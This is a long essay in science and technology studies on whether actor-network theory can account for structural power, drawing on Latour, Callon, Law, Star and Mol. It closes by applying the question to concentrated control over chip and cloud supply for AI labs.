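Recent restatements of the charge are less hostile to the method. Mladenović (2025), in *Beyond the Network*, suggests that actor-network theorists may be spreading power over so many actors that the idea stops meaning anything, rather than overlooking it. Mladenović credits the theory with showing how digital infrastructure affects what people can do. It has been less successful with the corporate monopolies, uneven regulation and global finance that existed before any particular digital network and influenced how it developed.

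Mladenović would keep tracing relations but replace networks with "power-laden assemblages". The term assemblage comes from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. Mladenović uses it for collections of people and things that have settled into lasting hierarchies, whereas the word network suggests something flexible and easy to undo. The new term is a useful reminder that some arrangements are much harder to change than others, but it does not give researchers a way to find out which ones, or why the same groups continue to dominate. Mladenović leaves open whether actor-network theory could include an account of lasting domination without giving up its defining assumptions.

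Mladenović and Prodanović propose combining actor-network theory with political economy, feminism and decolonial theory, which studies how colonial relations persist after formal empire. Their example is modern finance, in which banks, technology, law and multinational companies depend on one another so closely that the system is very hard to change. They think actor-network researchers can identify these relations, but should also ask why some networks last while others fail, and who benefits from those that last.

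In a footnote, they suggest using actor-network theory for highly unsettled situations and other theories to show how the results affect longer-lasting social and material conditions. Latour similarly concedes that conventional sociology works well for whatever has already settled. Mills asks how a researcher can tell whether something has settled. A new AI product may look unsettled because its makers change it every week, yet depend on contracts and patents that have hardly changed in years. Researchers who chose their theory by looking only at the product would decide too early that the contracts did not matter.

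Feenberg offers a more definite way to combine the two kinds of analysis, which he calls critical constructivism. It joins detailed studies of how people design technology to the critical theory of the Frankfurt School, a group of philosophers who argued that modern societies had narrowed reason to efficiency. His central concept is operational autonomy, the freedom of managers to make technical choices without consulting the people those choices affect. Managers choose among designs that count as efficient from their position. These designs tend to preserve their control, and later choices build on them. Everyone involved may have good technical reasons, but the options that would have suited the workers or the neighbours are never considered. Feenberg calls the resulting mixture of social and technical requirements a technical code.

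He uses this concept to explain a fact that is awkward for many Marxists. The Soviet Union abolished private ownership of industry, yet its managers controlled factory work much as Western managers did. Feenberg argues that the Soviets adopted machines and management methods developed by capitalist firms, along with the control built into them. Some social scientists concluded instead that modern machinery requires this kind of control. An actor-network researcher could check Feenberg's explanation by following the machines and the engineers. If he is right, a change of ownership may leave power in the workplace largely unchanged, because the equipment still embodies the earlier owners' choices.

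The argument about deskilling is better supported than Feenberg's claims about the internet. He attributes online surveillance and targeted advertising directly to control by a few large corporations, and contrasts the present with an earlier, decentralised internet. The order of events fits his theory, but the number of users and the cost of storing data also changed enormously over those years, so a comparison across time cannot isolate the effect of corporate control. A comparison between the commercial platforms and a large non-profit site such as Wikipedia, which does not sell targeted advertising, would be more informative. Feenberg also says that he cannot argue in his text for the claim that capitalism is a structure, and refers to social scientists from Adam Smith to Thomas Piketty. But his concept of operational autonomy does not depend on the whole of that claim, because a researcher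 can find out who makes a decision and whom they have to consult.

Feenberg's best case is the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, where lead got into the municipal supply. Residents noticed the water's colour and smell, and a scientist helping them tested it and identified the lead. To a chemist, lead is an element with a certain atomic weight, but the residents saw it as a threat to their children's brains and a sign of racial discrimination. Feenberg argues that ideas such as health let scientists and residents understand each other, so that a public complaint could become a technical requirement. The water system was a public service, so competition between firms cannot directly explain what went wrong. Operational autonomy can still apply, because public officials may also make decisions without answering to the people who drink the water.

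Feenberg says that the public almost always intervenes after a technology is in use. In Flint, people could complain before anyone had tested for lead because the water looked and smelled wrong. Lead has no colour or smell in water. If it had got into a supply that stayed clear, the same children would have been harmed, and there might have been no protest for a researcher to follow.

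## The actor-network reply that power is the thing to be explained

Actor-network theorists agree that ministries, employers and large companies often get their way, but they reject using power to explain it. If a researcher writes that engineers followed a ministry's wishes because the ministry was powerful, Callon, Latour and Law would ask how the ministry got into a position where engineers followed its wishes. They think research should begin with that question, and that the critics stop before asking it.

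### How small actors become large

The argument goes back to Callon and Latour's *Unscrewing the Big Leviathan* (1981). The title refers to Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as an artificial giant made up of the people who had agreed to let a sovereign speak for them. Hobbes's sovereign is an ordinary human being who speaks for a great many others. Callon and Latour extend this to every "macro-actor", such as a state or a multinational company. A macro-actor, they argue, is a small actor that has put many relations into black boxes. A company that has settled its wages, patents and supply contracts does not have to keep renegotiating them, so its directors can act as if thousands of people and machines were a single body. If the staff walk out, the company becomes a smaller actor again.

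*Networks*, an essay in *Radical Philosophy* on how British scholars received French social thought, explains that Callon and Latour criticised sociologists for using different concepts for small actors and large ones (macro-actors), which takes the difference in size for granted. They also thought that sociologists helped macro-actors grow by writing as if their size were already settled.

To show what black boxes contribute, Callon and Latour compare people with baboons. A baboon has little except its body and social skill to hold an alliance together, so it has to keep renewing the alliance by grooming, threatening or following others. People can build walls, sign contracts and wear uniforms, which keep working without constant attention, so they can rely on an earlier settlement instead of negotiating it again. This contrast is too sharp, because female baboons usually take a rank close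 to their mother's and can keep it for years without walls or contracts. Position in a lasting set of relations evidently matters even among animals that have almost no durable materials.

Their human example is EDF's electric car. EDF's engineers had announced that the petrol engine had no future, and Renault's engineers responded by reopening questions that EDF had treated as settled, including whether the new power sources would work and whether drivers wanted to give up petrol. A researcher who had started by assuming that either company was stronger would have struggled to explain part of what happened. But both were large state-owned companies, and Renault would probably not have worried about a lone inventor who made the same prediction. The case therefore shows that a company can lose an advantage, but not how much that advantage mattered.

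Callon and Latour's definition of an actor is close to Strange's idea of structural power. In a passage quoted in lecture notes from UBC (2019), an actor lays down "the rules of the game", including what counts as large or small, or lets a more powerful actor do so. The founders of actor-network theory therefore recognised from the start that some actors can set the terms on which others act. Unlike many of their critics, they expected to find somebody who sets those terms.

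### An order and the people who carry it out

In *The power of associations*, Latour (1986) starts from the puzzle that a general who has power but gives no orders makes nothing happen, and when the general does give an order, the soldiers do the marching. Latour concludes that nobody can own power the way they own a coat, because power consists of what other people do.

He contrasts two models of how an order takes effect. In the diffusion model, the order gets its force from the person who issues it and keeps moving until something resists, so a researcher only has to explain the failures. In the translation model, the order has no force of its own. Everyone who receives it may obey, ignore or change it, and those who obey have their own reasons. Suppose an education minister tells schools to adopt a new textbook. One head teacher complies because the old books are falling apart, and another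 because an inspector is due. On the translation model, a researcher has to explain their compliance as carefully as another school's refusal.

This leads to the charge of circularity. A researcher says that the schools complied because the minister was powerful and, when asked for evidence of that power, answers that the schools complied. This resembles Molière's joke about a doctor who explains that opium sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Latour allows researchers to use "power" as a name for the result of many people's actions, but never as the cause of those actions. He treats society in the same way, and *Vers une géographie des associations hétérogènes* (Tollis, 2012) opens with his sentence on it: "Society is not what holds us together, it is what is held together".

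Latour is right about explanations in which obedience is the only evidence of power, but researchers can often identify power in some other way. Suppose two managers each ask their 50 staff to work unpaid overtime, and only the first manager can dismiss people. If 40 of the first manager's staff agree and only 10 of the second's, and the departments are otherwise alike, the right to dismiss helps to explain the difference. A researcher could have found that right in the employment contracts before either manager asked for anything. Even the dormitive virtue has some content, since it locates the cause of sleep in the opium rather than in the patient's expectations, and a trial with dummy pills could prove it wrong.

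Latour's rule that power is only an effect also leaves out time. If soldiers obey on Monday, each has reason to expect the others to obey on Tuesday. A soldier who refuses alone will be punished, although the officer could punish nobody if they all refused. The officer's power on Tuesday is therefore both an effect of what the soldiers did on Monday and a cause of what they do next. Latour is correct that the officer depends on the soldiers, but no single soldier can take advantage of this without knowing what the rest will do. A researcher who asks the soldiers only for their own reasons could miss this constraint.

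### What makes power last

Power often lasts, which needs explaining if it consists of what others do, since they might stop. Latour explains it in "Technology is Society Made Durable", a chapter in *A Sociology of Monsters* (1991), edited by Law. In his example, a hotel manager wants guests to leave their room keys at the front desk. Asking them does little good, and neither does a sign. The manager then attaches a heavy metal weight to each key, and nearly all the guests hand their keys in because they don't want to carry the weight around.

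Latour points out that these guests are now getting rid of a nuisance, which happens to suit the manager, rather than obeying the original request. The manager also has to keep up the reminders and signs as well as the weights. In a second version of the story, the manager drops the reminders and signs and relies on the weights alone, and the guests carry off the keys with the weights attached.

Latour's longer example, which he takes from the historian R. V. Jenkins, is George Eastman's invention of the Kodak camera and the mass market for it. Latour divides the story into 36 steps and notes at each one who and what was on Eastman's side and what still stood in his way. Serious amateur photographers rejected Eastman's roll film because it produced worse pictures than plates did. Eastman turned to people who had never developed a photograph and sold them a 25-dollar camera that took 100 pictures.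 His company would then remove and develop the film. By 1899 it had sold hundreds of thousands of cameras. Latour says customers by then had practically nowhere else to go, but this domination came at the end of the story and so cannot explain how Eastman achieved it.

However, several steps depend on money. An investor, Strong, put capital into the business early. Eastman's company later bought a very expensive patent that stood in its way, and just before the final step it bought the remaining patents. Latour records these purchases but does not ask how many people had a promising film and no investor. His account supports the claim that Eastman's domination came late, but Eastman may have had an important advantage over other inventors long before then.

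Callon's chapter in the same volume gives a more exact account of how an arrangement lasts. He calls a translation irreversible to the extent that people cannot return to a time when it was one option among several, and that it determines later translations. He thinks nobody can settle this in advance, since an arrangement proves its strength only when someone challenges it. He also proposes that an arrangement with many connections of different kinds will usually resist change better, because anyone who changes one part has to redefine the others. For example, a company that wanted to replace the petrol engine in cars in the 1970s also had to think about filling stations, mechanics' training and fuel taxes.

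Callon concedes more to the critics than Latour does. He describes laws and customs that determine who owns a product, who may sign a scientific article and who may speak for whom, and says these rules reduce the number of possible actors. If an employer recognises only one union, for instance, machinists outside it may have no spokesman in talks about a new lathe. Callon can therefore explain why some people are missing from a negotiation, which Winner had said constructivists could not do.

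Callon's proposal for measuring agreement is less helpful. He suggests counting how often the relevant texts repeat the same definition of the actors and their relations. But a factory's documents could agree just as closely when the workers have given up complaining about the new lathe as when they like it.

### Where to find something large

Latour also demands that researchers be able to say where a large structure is. He argues that the large scale exists in the small, local places where people use forms and formulas to add up many interactions, and that it does not surround everyday life (Latour, 1999).

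Latour (2005), in *Reassembling the Social*, develops this into a rule for research. An army's command room is no bigger than other rooms. It has maps, screens and lines to units in the field, and if the lines fail, the commander can direct only the people in the room. The size of a Wall Street trading room likewise comes from its connections. Latour calls such rooms oligoptica, a word he coined for places where people see very little but see it well. As a provocative slogan for his approach, he offers Margaret Thatcher's remark that there is no such thing as society, but says his reasons are very different from hers. He means that "society" is a name for associations that researchers still have to explain.

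This is a good discipline for anyone inclined to blame "the system". If a researcher were studying a government's dollar loan, it would send them to the Federal Reserve. It works less well for a pattern that isn't produced in any one place, such as the pay gap between men and women. People may first learn of the gap from a statistical office, but women earned less before the office published its figures.

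Places that can substitute for one another are also a problem. If one trading room closes, its clients can take their business to another, and the companies they invest in will face much the same pressure for profits. The pressure does not depend on any particular room, so a researcher who looks at what each room contributes will underestimate their combined effect. Mills calls actor-network theory ill-suited to producing knowledge of social structures and centres of power. This seems wrong about centres, since Latour's rule works best for finding places such as command rooms and central banks, but it is closer to the truth about pressures that have no centre.

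### Whether the theory can deal with capital

Marxist critics would say that capital is the most important of those pressures. In *Is ANT a critique of capital?*, the sociologist Fabian Muniesa examines what Callon and Latour wrote about capital. He finds a promising start in Latour's study, in the late 1970s, of how scientists convert their credibility into funding and the funding into new results, which bring more credibility. Latour treated capital as this process of conversion and acknowledged a debt to Marx.

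Muniesa thinks Callon and Latour then became too interested in markets. Callon wrote about how people design auctions and organise competition. But a trader wants a good price today, while an investor wants a future return and will often pay extra for a company with no competitors. Muniesa thinks the theory has therefore been applied much more to trade than to investment. Latour's later long catalogue of the ways in which things exist for modern people had no separate entry for capital, although the philosopher Isabelle Stengers had pressed him on this at a meeting in 2007.

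Muniesa proposes that researchers should study capitalisation, which means treating something as an asset and valuing it by the return it can bring. Financial analysts usually do this by discounting, which means dividing an income expected in *n* years by (1 + *r*)ⁿ, where *r* is the yearly return the investor requires. Suppose a new drug would bring in $1 billion in 20 years' time. At a required return of 10 per cent it is worth about $149 million today, and at 3 per cent about $554 million. If the drug costs $300 million to develop, an investor who requires 10 per cent will turn it down and one who requires 3 per cent will pay for it.

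An actor-network researcher could study this calculation well. Somebody in an office chooses the rate, and the files may still hold the rejected proposals, so the researcher might learn about drugs that were never made. It is harder to explain why the analyst chose 10 per cent. The reason is probably that clients could move their money elsewhere if they expected a lower return. They need not threaten to do so, and a chemist who knows the usual rate may never propose the cheaper drug. Studying the calculation can therefore lead back to the kind of unused power that the critics described.

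Muniesa answers his own question by saying that actor-network theory could become a critique of capital, but that most of the work remains to be done. He uses "critique" to mean examining the tensions within a concept from every side, not deciding whether capital is right or wrong, so even the finished work might disappoint a Marxist.

Michael Guggenheim, a sociologist writing in the same volume, explains that actor-network theorists distrust the word "capitalism" because they think people who use it jump from a complicated set of arrangements to a single problematic whole. He replies that actor-network theorists make a similar jump when they dismiss the rest of social science without studying how other social scientists work. His reply does not justify the jump to "capitalism", but it does mean that the demand to show the steps in an argument applies to both sides.

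### Whether power can be stored

In his 1991 chapter Latour writes that domination is never "a capital that can be stored in a bank", because people have to keep using and repairing it. Law, by contrast, argues in "Power, Discretion and Strategy", his chapter in the same volume, that people can store power as well as exercise it. He also admits in his introduction that his field has said little about class, race or gender. His argument about storage draws on the sociologist Barry Barnes, who described power as discretion over what others are able and ready to do. A manager with an approved budget, for example, can do things tomorrow that a colleague without one cannot, even if neither spends anything today. But Law holds that stored power still depends on relations that may fail, so the budget is useless if the finance office refuses to pay.

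Latour's comparison with a bank supports Law. A bank deposit is a promise that other people have to keep, as customers of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International discovered when regulators closed it in 1991. But while the promise holds, a depositor has money even when not spending it, and a landlord may accept the depositor as a tenant because of it. Something that needs upkeep can still be a cause, just as the bridges on Long Island need repairs but stop buses.

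Law therefore concedes much of the charge about structural power, since he accepts that people can have power while not using it. He does not concede that structures exist apart from the relations that make them up. Elder-Vass also explains an organisation's powers by its parts and their relations, so the two positions are closer than they appear in the argument between realists and actor-network theorists.

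Even Latour leaves some room for stored power. He defines an actor by a list of its responses to trials, and allows that once the list is stable, a researcher can use it to predict what the actor will do. He says the traditional notion of power works well enough in those cases, though they interest him least. The critics focus on them because they would expect an arrangement that has been stable for decades to include people who no longer think of objecting.

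The actor-network reply is a good argument against researchers who mention power without showing how it works. It does not refute the claim that power can come from position, because a critic can show how such power works by pointing to a right of dismissal or a required rate of return. Actor-network theorists have more difficulty with power that nobody has tested. If a ministry has never cancelled a project, its list of trials contains no cancellations. But if a new law removed only the ministry's right to cancel, and the engineers then began to propose designs they had never put forward before, the unused right had probably been affecting their work all along.

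## Revisions that bring excluded people and absent things into the analysis

Law's admission in 1991 that his field had said little about class, race or gender was part of a wider criticism of science and technology studies. In his introduction to *A Sociology of Monsters*, he wrote that much of the field's best research was "more or less blind" to how societies distribute advantage and suffering, though he made an exception for feminists and for researchers who study control of the workplace. He traced part of the blindness to actor-network theory's rule of following the actors.

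Law's example is the historian Thomas Hughes's account of how Thomas Edison developed electricity supply in New York. Edison worked on the light bulb, calculated the cost of laying cables, and once brought politicians to his laboratory in New Jersey to impress them with strings of electric lights. Hughes could move easily between physics, economics and politics because Edison had done so before him. But in Law's view, such a history depends on what Edison noticed. If Edison took no interest in the position of women, a researcher who follows him will find little about it. Hughes gained some distance from Edison by comparing electricity supply in the United States, Germany and Britain.

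Law also saw a sampling problem. Latour studied Louis Pasteur to show that Pasteur's greatness came from his allies, but his subject was still a great man. Law wanted researchers to study victims as well as heroes and find out how their fates came to differ. Sometimes a small difference grows into a large one. An IBM computer and one from its British rival Acorn might have cost about the same, but once more people owned IBMs, an IBM owner had more people to share programs with. Someone who interviewed only IBM's managers would learn how the company grew, but not much about the people left with Acorns. Law's remedy is sensible, but researchers can use it only if they can recognise who the victims are.

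### Scraping off the onions

The sociologist Susan Leigh Star, then Law's colleague at Keele University, suggested starting with people who do not fit. In her essay in the same book, Star explains that raw or lightly cooked onions give her stomach pain and nausea for hours. One afternoon, late for a meeting, she ordered a hamburger without onions at McDonald's and waited 45 minutes while the staff quickly served everyone around her. Some months later she tried again with friends, who had finished lunch by the time hers arrived. On her next visit to a fast-food restaurant, she ordered what everyone else was having and scraped the onions off with a spare plastic knife.

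Star argues that no network is stable for everyone, and that a network's apparent stability often depends on the private efforts of people its standards do not fit. Most customers find McDonald's orderly, but it caused trouble for Star, who is allergic to onions. Companies adapt to groups that are large or visible enough. McDonald's added salad bars for dieters, and airlines label meals for passengers who keep kosher or avoid salt. People with an onion allergy have no such influence. Star reports that when she asks for a meal without onions, she gets onions about four times out of five, in restaurants of every quality all over the world, and that she often spends half the meal checking her plate.

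A researcher timing Star's three visits from the counter would have recorded long waits for the first two and an ordinary wait for the third, when she placed an ordinary order and did the extra work herself. If the company judged its service by waiting times, its figures would have improved although the food still didn't suit her. The better people cope with a standard that does not fit them, the less evidence of the problem a researcher will find.

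Star makes the same point about Latour's automatic door closer. Latour had written that the device works well if one sets aside maintenance and the few groups it discriminates against. Star replies that there is no analytical reason to set them aside. She would begin by asking who benefits, which requires finding out who cannot get through the door.

Some of the missing people are inside the network. Pasteur received the credit for work done by technicians, secretaries and wives, which Star calls invisible work. AI data workers are in a similar position. Star thinks invisible work may help to explain why productivity fell at many firms after they bought expensive computers. For example, a clerk who normally handles 40 forms in an eight-hour day will handle only 30 if re-entering details that a new system rejected takes two hours. The clerk's measured productivity will fall by a quarter, although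 the clerk is working just as hard.

A drop in output may therefore be a sign of invisible work, but poor training could cause the same drop, so somebody has to watch the clerk to find out which it is. Nobody would find Star's scraping by looking at output, because she did it in her own time and McDonald's sold the same number of hamburgers.

The essay is better at showing who is burdened by a standard than at showing whether the burden is too great. Star places her allergy on a continuum with the much greater suffering of people in wheelchairs who cannot enter a building. She does not want to abolish standards, and she doubts that any company could adapt to everyone. Even if McDonald's offered every possible option, she would not eat there if she had joined a league that morning to protect small family businesses. Since every standard fails to fit somebody, a researcher still has to decide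 which cases matter by asking how badly people suffer and whether they have an alternative.

### People in the wrong category

Star could describe the onion problem because she had it herself. In her later work *Residual Categories*, Star (2010) considers how such people appear in official records. Most forms and surveys have a category for whatever does not fit, such as "none of the above" or "not elsewhere classified", and she looks at what ends up there. In the late 1970s an unusual cancer, Kaposi's sarcoma, began to appear among younger men in San Francisco. Doctors had previously seen it mainly in elderly men of Jewish or Eastern European descent. An early name for AIDS, "gay-related immune deficiency", tied the disease to gay men. Cases among people who had caught it from blood transfusions or while working in health care remained unexplained for several years.

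A residual category at least gives researchers somewhere to look. The standard list of occupations in Australia and New Zealand has 77 such categories for jobs held by too few people to get their own entry. Star remarks that prime minister would be one of these jobs under a purely numerical rule, and that a similar rule would hide a few cases of bubonic plague. A health officer who knew this could read through the unclassified cases instead of waiting for their number to grow.

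But some people are overlooked because they are recorded in the wrong category. Star met a homeless young man in San Diego who had a prescription for HIV drugs and sold them to buy food. Officials counted him as receiving treatment. They knew from overall figures and fieldwork that some patients sold their drugs, but, as with Star's third hamburger, there was nothing odd in his own record to investigate.

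### A theory that can include everything

In "Otherness and the Actor Network" (1994), Nick Lee and Steve Brown described a problem with adding people whom earlier studies left out. They compared the theory's willingness to count anything as an actor to extending the right to vote, and objected that a theory able to include everything leaves nothing outside it. When a critic says that machinists or microbes are missing, the theorist can add them to the network and describe them in the same terms as everyone else. Theorists then never find anything the theory cannot describe, and may come to think that they can speak for everything.

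Actor-network studies can still leave people out. Callon's vocabulary would have allowed him to describe the people whom the scallop biologists overlooked, but he did not. The objection is more convincing about how researchers portray the people they do include. If a study treats every actor as trying to enlist others, someone who only wants to be left alone will look like an actor who has failed to find allies. Star had seen this danger, and wrote that listening to people often means refusing to translate them. An inclusive vocabulary can also give false confidence, since a study that names 40 different actors looks thorough even if it has missed others.

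### The formula for a shaking wing

Law and the philosopher Annemarie Mol tried to give the theory an outside by showing that an object can depend on what it leaves out. The example in Law and Mol (2001), in *Situating technoscience*, is a formula that aircraft designers used in the 1950s for the wing of a light bomber. Vertical gusts of air shake an aircraft, which passengers experience as turbulence, and the designers needed to keep the shaking within limits. Their formula amounts to:

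G = (M × a × S) / W

G, the gust response, is how strongly the aircraft reacts to a gust. M is its speed as a multiple of the speed of sound, S is its wing area and W is its weight. The lift slope, a, is how much the wing's lift changes with the angle at which it meets the air, at speeds close to that of sound. An aircraft therefore shakes more if it is faster, lighter or has a larger wing. Doubling the speed alone would double G, and the designers could bring it back down by halving the wing area.

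The designers could not calculate from the formula how much shaking was too much. To find out, pilots flew fast and low, where the air is denser and gusts are worse, sometimes in aircraft meant for high altitudes. Some tried to fly while vomiting. Many climbed out of the cockpit shaking and choking, and pilots often complained of blurred vision. As far as Law and Mol know, nobody died. The flights gave the designers a limit for G, which they could write on a sheet of paper in a clean office.

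The other terms also depend on things absent from the page. The designers wanted M to be at least about 1, because they believed that Soviet missiles would destroy a slower aircraft. They could not shrink the wing to reduce the shaking, since the bomber had to take off from short, camouflaged airstrips in case of a Soviet attack. Its weight depended on bureaucratic disputes about how big it should be, and wind-tunnel tests helped establish the lift slope.

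Law and Mol argue that a researcher who treats all this as one more network will miss that the limit for G depends both on the sick pilots and on leaving them out, because a formula cannot include a frightened, vomiting man. They call this relation "fire", since the formula keeps its shape through a flickering between what is on the page and what is not. The metaphor seems less useful than the example. A researcher could trace the limit back to the pilots through test reports, much as in an ordinary actor-network study. The example improves on ordinary practice by giving researchers a reason to do this for every number, asking who had to do what before anyone could write it down.

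The missiles are a harder case because they influenced the wing even though the war in which the Soviet Union would have fired them never happened. An unrealized outcome can therefore leave traces if somebody expects it and acts accordingly. But Law and Mol describe the Soviet capabilities as "real or imagined", and the designers would have used the same formula in either case. A researcher who traces M to its origin learns what military planners believed about the missiles, but would need evidence about the missiles themselves, such as their range and accuracy, to find out whether the planners were right.

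### What an account admits and what it hides

Three years later, *After Method* (Law, 2004) generalised the argument by distinguishing two kinds of absence. A manifest absence is something outside an account that is acknowledged in it as relevant. Otherness is Law's term for what an account depends on but hides. If the designers' report gave Soviet missiles as the reason for the bomber's speed, the missiles were a manifest absence. If it gave a limit for G without mentioning how anyone had arrived at it, the sick pilots belonged to Otherness.

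Law suggests three reasons why things disappear from an account. Some things are routine, like the contents of a black box. Others seem insignificant, like the taste of the food Law and Mol ate while writing their paper, which they say is both present in the paper and absent from it. The third reason is repression, which Law connects with research on how white men's dominance has relied on treating women and Black people as Other.

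Critics of actor-network theory care most about repression, which can be hard to distinguish from insignificance. Managers who never consulted the machinists about a new lathe would probably say that the machinists' opinions were not relevant, and might sincerely believe it. One test is to add what was left out and see whether the account is still convincing. Knowing what the authors had for lunch would not make a paper about aircraft less convincing, but including the machinists' injuries might greatly weaken a report that calls the lathe efficient.

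Law thinks no account could include everything, because the world always exceeds what people can know about it. If he is right, a critic who wants to refute a study by pointing to an omission has to explain why the omission matters. Law also holds that research methods help to create the realities they describe, so choosing a method is partly a political decision. This gives researchers a reason to care about whom they leave out, but it does not help them find those people.

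Law acknowledges that conventional methods sometimes do this well. His examples include studies, often statistical, showing that old, isolated or poor people are more vulnerable in disasters. An old man who dies alone in a heatwave may have had no contact with the officials who wrote the emergency plan, and they may have written it without thinking of people like him. A researcher who followed the officials or looked for hidden influences on the plan would not find him. But a count of deaths by age and household could show that people like him had died in unusually large numbers. The methods that Law considers too narrow can therefore find some people whom his own approach would miss.

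### Latour's plasma

In *Reassembling the Social*, Latour suggests a wider outside than Law's. He uses the word "plasma" for whatever nobody has yet measured, organised or connected to anything else. He compares all the social connections his book traces to the underground railway in London, and the plasma to the rest of the city, including its buildings, plants, cats and weather. He insists that the plasma is unknown rather than hidden.

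Plasma answers Lee and Brown's objection, because it means that even a perfect network study would leave out most of the world. Latour also uses it to explain sudden changes, such as armies disappearing within a week, the Soviet Union collapsing within months, and quiet citizens turning into revolutionary crowds. He thinks such events draw on a vast number of ingredients that nobody had taken into account. But explaining events by plasma has the same fault that he finds in explaining them by power. Someone who says that the Soviet Union collapsed because of its plasma has named no cause, and could have explained its survival in the same way.

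Latour may intend plasma more as a warning than as an explanation, since he tells sociologists not to fill in the blanks. He has in mind critics who fill them with words such as domination and treat any objection from the people they study as further proof. He adds that people cannot fight a force that is invisible and everywhere, but can test smaller ties one at a time and perhaps change them. This advice is little help to someone who must decide before the facts are known.

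Law and Mol describe a case that shows the difficulty. Many villages in Zimbabwe use a hand-operated water pump called the bush pump. International standards allow very few *E. coli* bacteria per litre of clean water. Some of the pumps meet this standard and others fail it, but nobody has tested the great majority, because the country has few laboratories. In Latour's terms, the number of bacteria in an untested well belongs to the plasma. A health officer should not invent a figure for it or treat it as zero. The officer could estimate the risk from tests on similar wells nearby, but that would mean ignoring Latour's advice.

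### Absences that leave no mark

The wing formula is a good example for Law and Mol because the designers' limit for G depended on the missing people, the pilots. If the pilots had coped better, the designers would presumably have set a higher limit, so a researcher can work back from the limit to the pilots. This does not work for people who are affected by a thing but had no effect on it. A bomber's weight includes its bombs, so a persistent researcher might get from W to the targets. But unless somebody considered the people living near those targets when choosing the bombs, the designers would have written down the same weight however many people lived there.

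Law's idea of Otherness does not cover these residents, because he reserves it for things on which an account depends. Latour's plasma includes them, but only along with everything else that nobody has traced. Star's approach is more promising, since a researcher can start with the people who would suffer and work towards the aircraft. The researcher must still think of those people first, and may need a map of where people live that has nothing to do with the aircraft.

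Events that nobody expected are even harder to include in the analysis. The missiles influenced the wing's design because planners feared them. Suppose instead that the metal in the wing would crack after 2,000 hours of flight and no one suspected it. The designers' papers would not mention the danger, there would be no victims to interview, and a researcher could follow every connection in the project without learning of it. But the weakness would already be in the metal, and engineers could find it by bending samples back and forth until they broke.

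## Whether tracing connections can reveal concentrated control over AI

Suppose an AI lab buys all its chips from one supplier. Each chip is worth 100 to the lab, and the supplier charges 50. In world A, another company makes equally good chips and would also sell them for 50. In world B, nobody else makes them. The orders, invoices and deliveries are identical in both worlds. But if the supplier raised its price to 100, the lab would switch to the other company in world A, while in world B it would have to pay or do without.

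The supplier in world B may never raise its price, perhaps because its managers want the lab to grow into a bigger customer or worry that a higher price would attract a competitor. The supplier's position could still affect the lab, whose staff might put up with late deliveries they would complain about in world A.

A researcher who studied only the sales could not tell which world the lab was in. Actor-network theorists can reply that a rival's absence has causes, and that researchers can often trace them. A company that tried to make the chips may have gone bankrupt, lost a patent case or failed to find investors. In world A, researchers could trace the rival's factory and price list. On this view, a researcher who confuses the two worlds has stopped tracing too early.

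The reply is correct, but the researcher needs a reason to keep tracing. If the lab has never asked the rival for a quote, the researcher will not find the rival by following the lab's dealings with its supplier. The researcher has to ask where else the lab could buy chips, even if nobody at the lab has raised the question. Callon ruled out such questions at St Brieuc when he admitted only actors whom the biologists had invoked. A less strict follower of the theory could ask them without needing a theory of capitalism.

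Even if we find a rival, the lab may still depend heavily on the supplier. Suppose the lab needs 100 chips and the rival can make only 20. If the supplier doubled its price to 100, it would lose 20 sales but take in 8,000 from the other 80, compared with 5,000 before. One measure of the lab's dependence is what it would lose if the supplier refused to serve it. It would lose nothing in world A, 5,000 in world B, and 4,000 when the rival can make 20 chips. In that last case the lab has two possible suppliers, but its position is much closer to world B than to world A.

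### From chip factories to AI labs

The real supply chain starts with the machines that print circuits onto silicon. The most advanced chips require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Factories called foundries use these machines to make chips that other companies, such as Nvidia, design. Taiwan's TSMC, the largest foundry company, had a record 72.5 per cent of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts Samsung second with 5.9 per cent and the Chinese company SMIC third with 5.4 per cent.

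These shares depend on what counts as the market. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects TSMC's share in 2026 to be 44 per cent of a broader market that also includes companies making chips of their own design. Neither figure shows whether TSMC's customers are in world A or world B. A company can have most of a market because customers prefer it to rivals who are ready to serve them, or because no other company can serve them.

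Prices are better evidence. Zeng reports that TSMC raised its prices by more than 5 per cent while some of its most advanced production lines were at full capacity. A supplier in world B could do that, but a shortage would push prices up even if there were many suppliers. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) attributes part of the industry's record revenue to continuing shortages of the advanced processes that AI chips need. If prices stayed high after new factories opened, a lack of rivals would be the more likely explanation.

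TSMC has possible rivals. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung released chips made with "2-nanometre" processes, the newest generation, in the first quarter of 2026, while analysts did not expect TSMC's first until the third. These were Intel's and Samsung's own processors for computers and phones, so they show that both companies have the technology, but not that either could make another company's AI chips in TSMC's volumes. An AI chip designer may therefore be like the lab whose second supplier can make only 20 chips. To check this, a researcher would have to find out how much Intel and Samsung could supply and how long a designer would need to adapt a chip to their factories.

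SMIC is growing faster than either of the two companies ranked above it, with revenue up 20 per cent in one quarter. But TrendForce also reports that makers of televisions and computers were buying chips early, which tightened supply of some older processes. SMIC's growth alone is therefore weak evidence that an AI lab could use it in place of TSMC.

Many AI labs rent their computing power from cloud companies. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received 67 per cent of business spending on cloud infrastructure worldwide. This part of the chain looks more like world A, since it has three large sellers and new ones can enter. Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* reports that CoreWeave, which specialises in computing for AI, went from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue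 in two years, though this was only about 1.3 per cent of the market.

However, the cloud companies depend on the same factories. CoreWeave rents out Nvidia's chips, Amazon and Google also use chips of their own design, and TSMC makes most of them. If TSMC stopped production, every cloud company would run short of chips at about the same time, so a lab with three cloud contracts would be little safer than a lab with one. A researcher who considered the cloud companies one at a time would correctly find that the lab could replace any of them, but would miss their shared dependence on TSMC.

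Some of these companies are connected in several ways. Amazon and Google have both invested in the AI lab Anthropic, sell it computing power and compete with it. OpenAI buys a lot of cloud services, but Synergy Research Group also lists it among the fastest-growing smaller cloud providers. Actor-network theory suits these cases because a researcher doesn't have to decide in advance whether Google is Anthropic's supplier, part-owner or rival.

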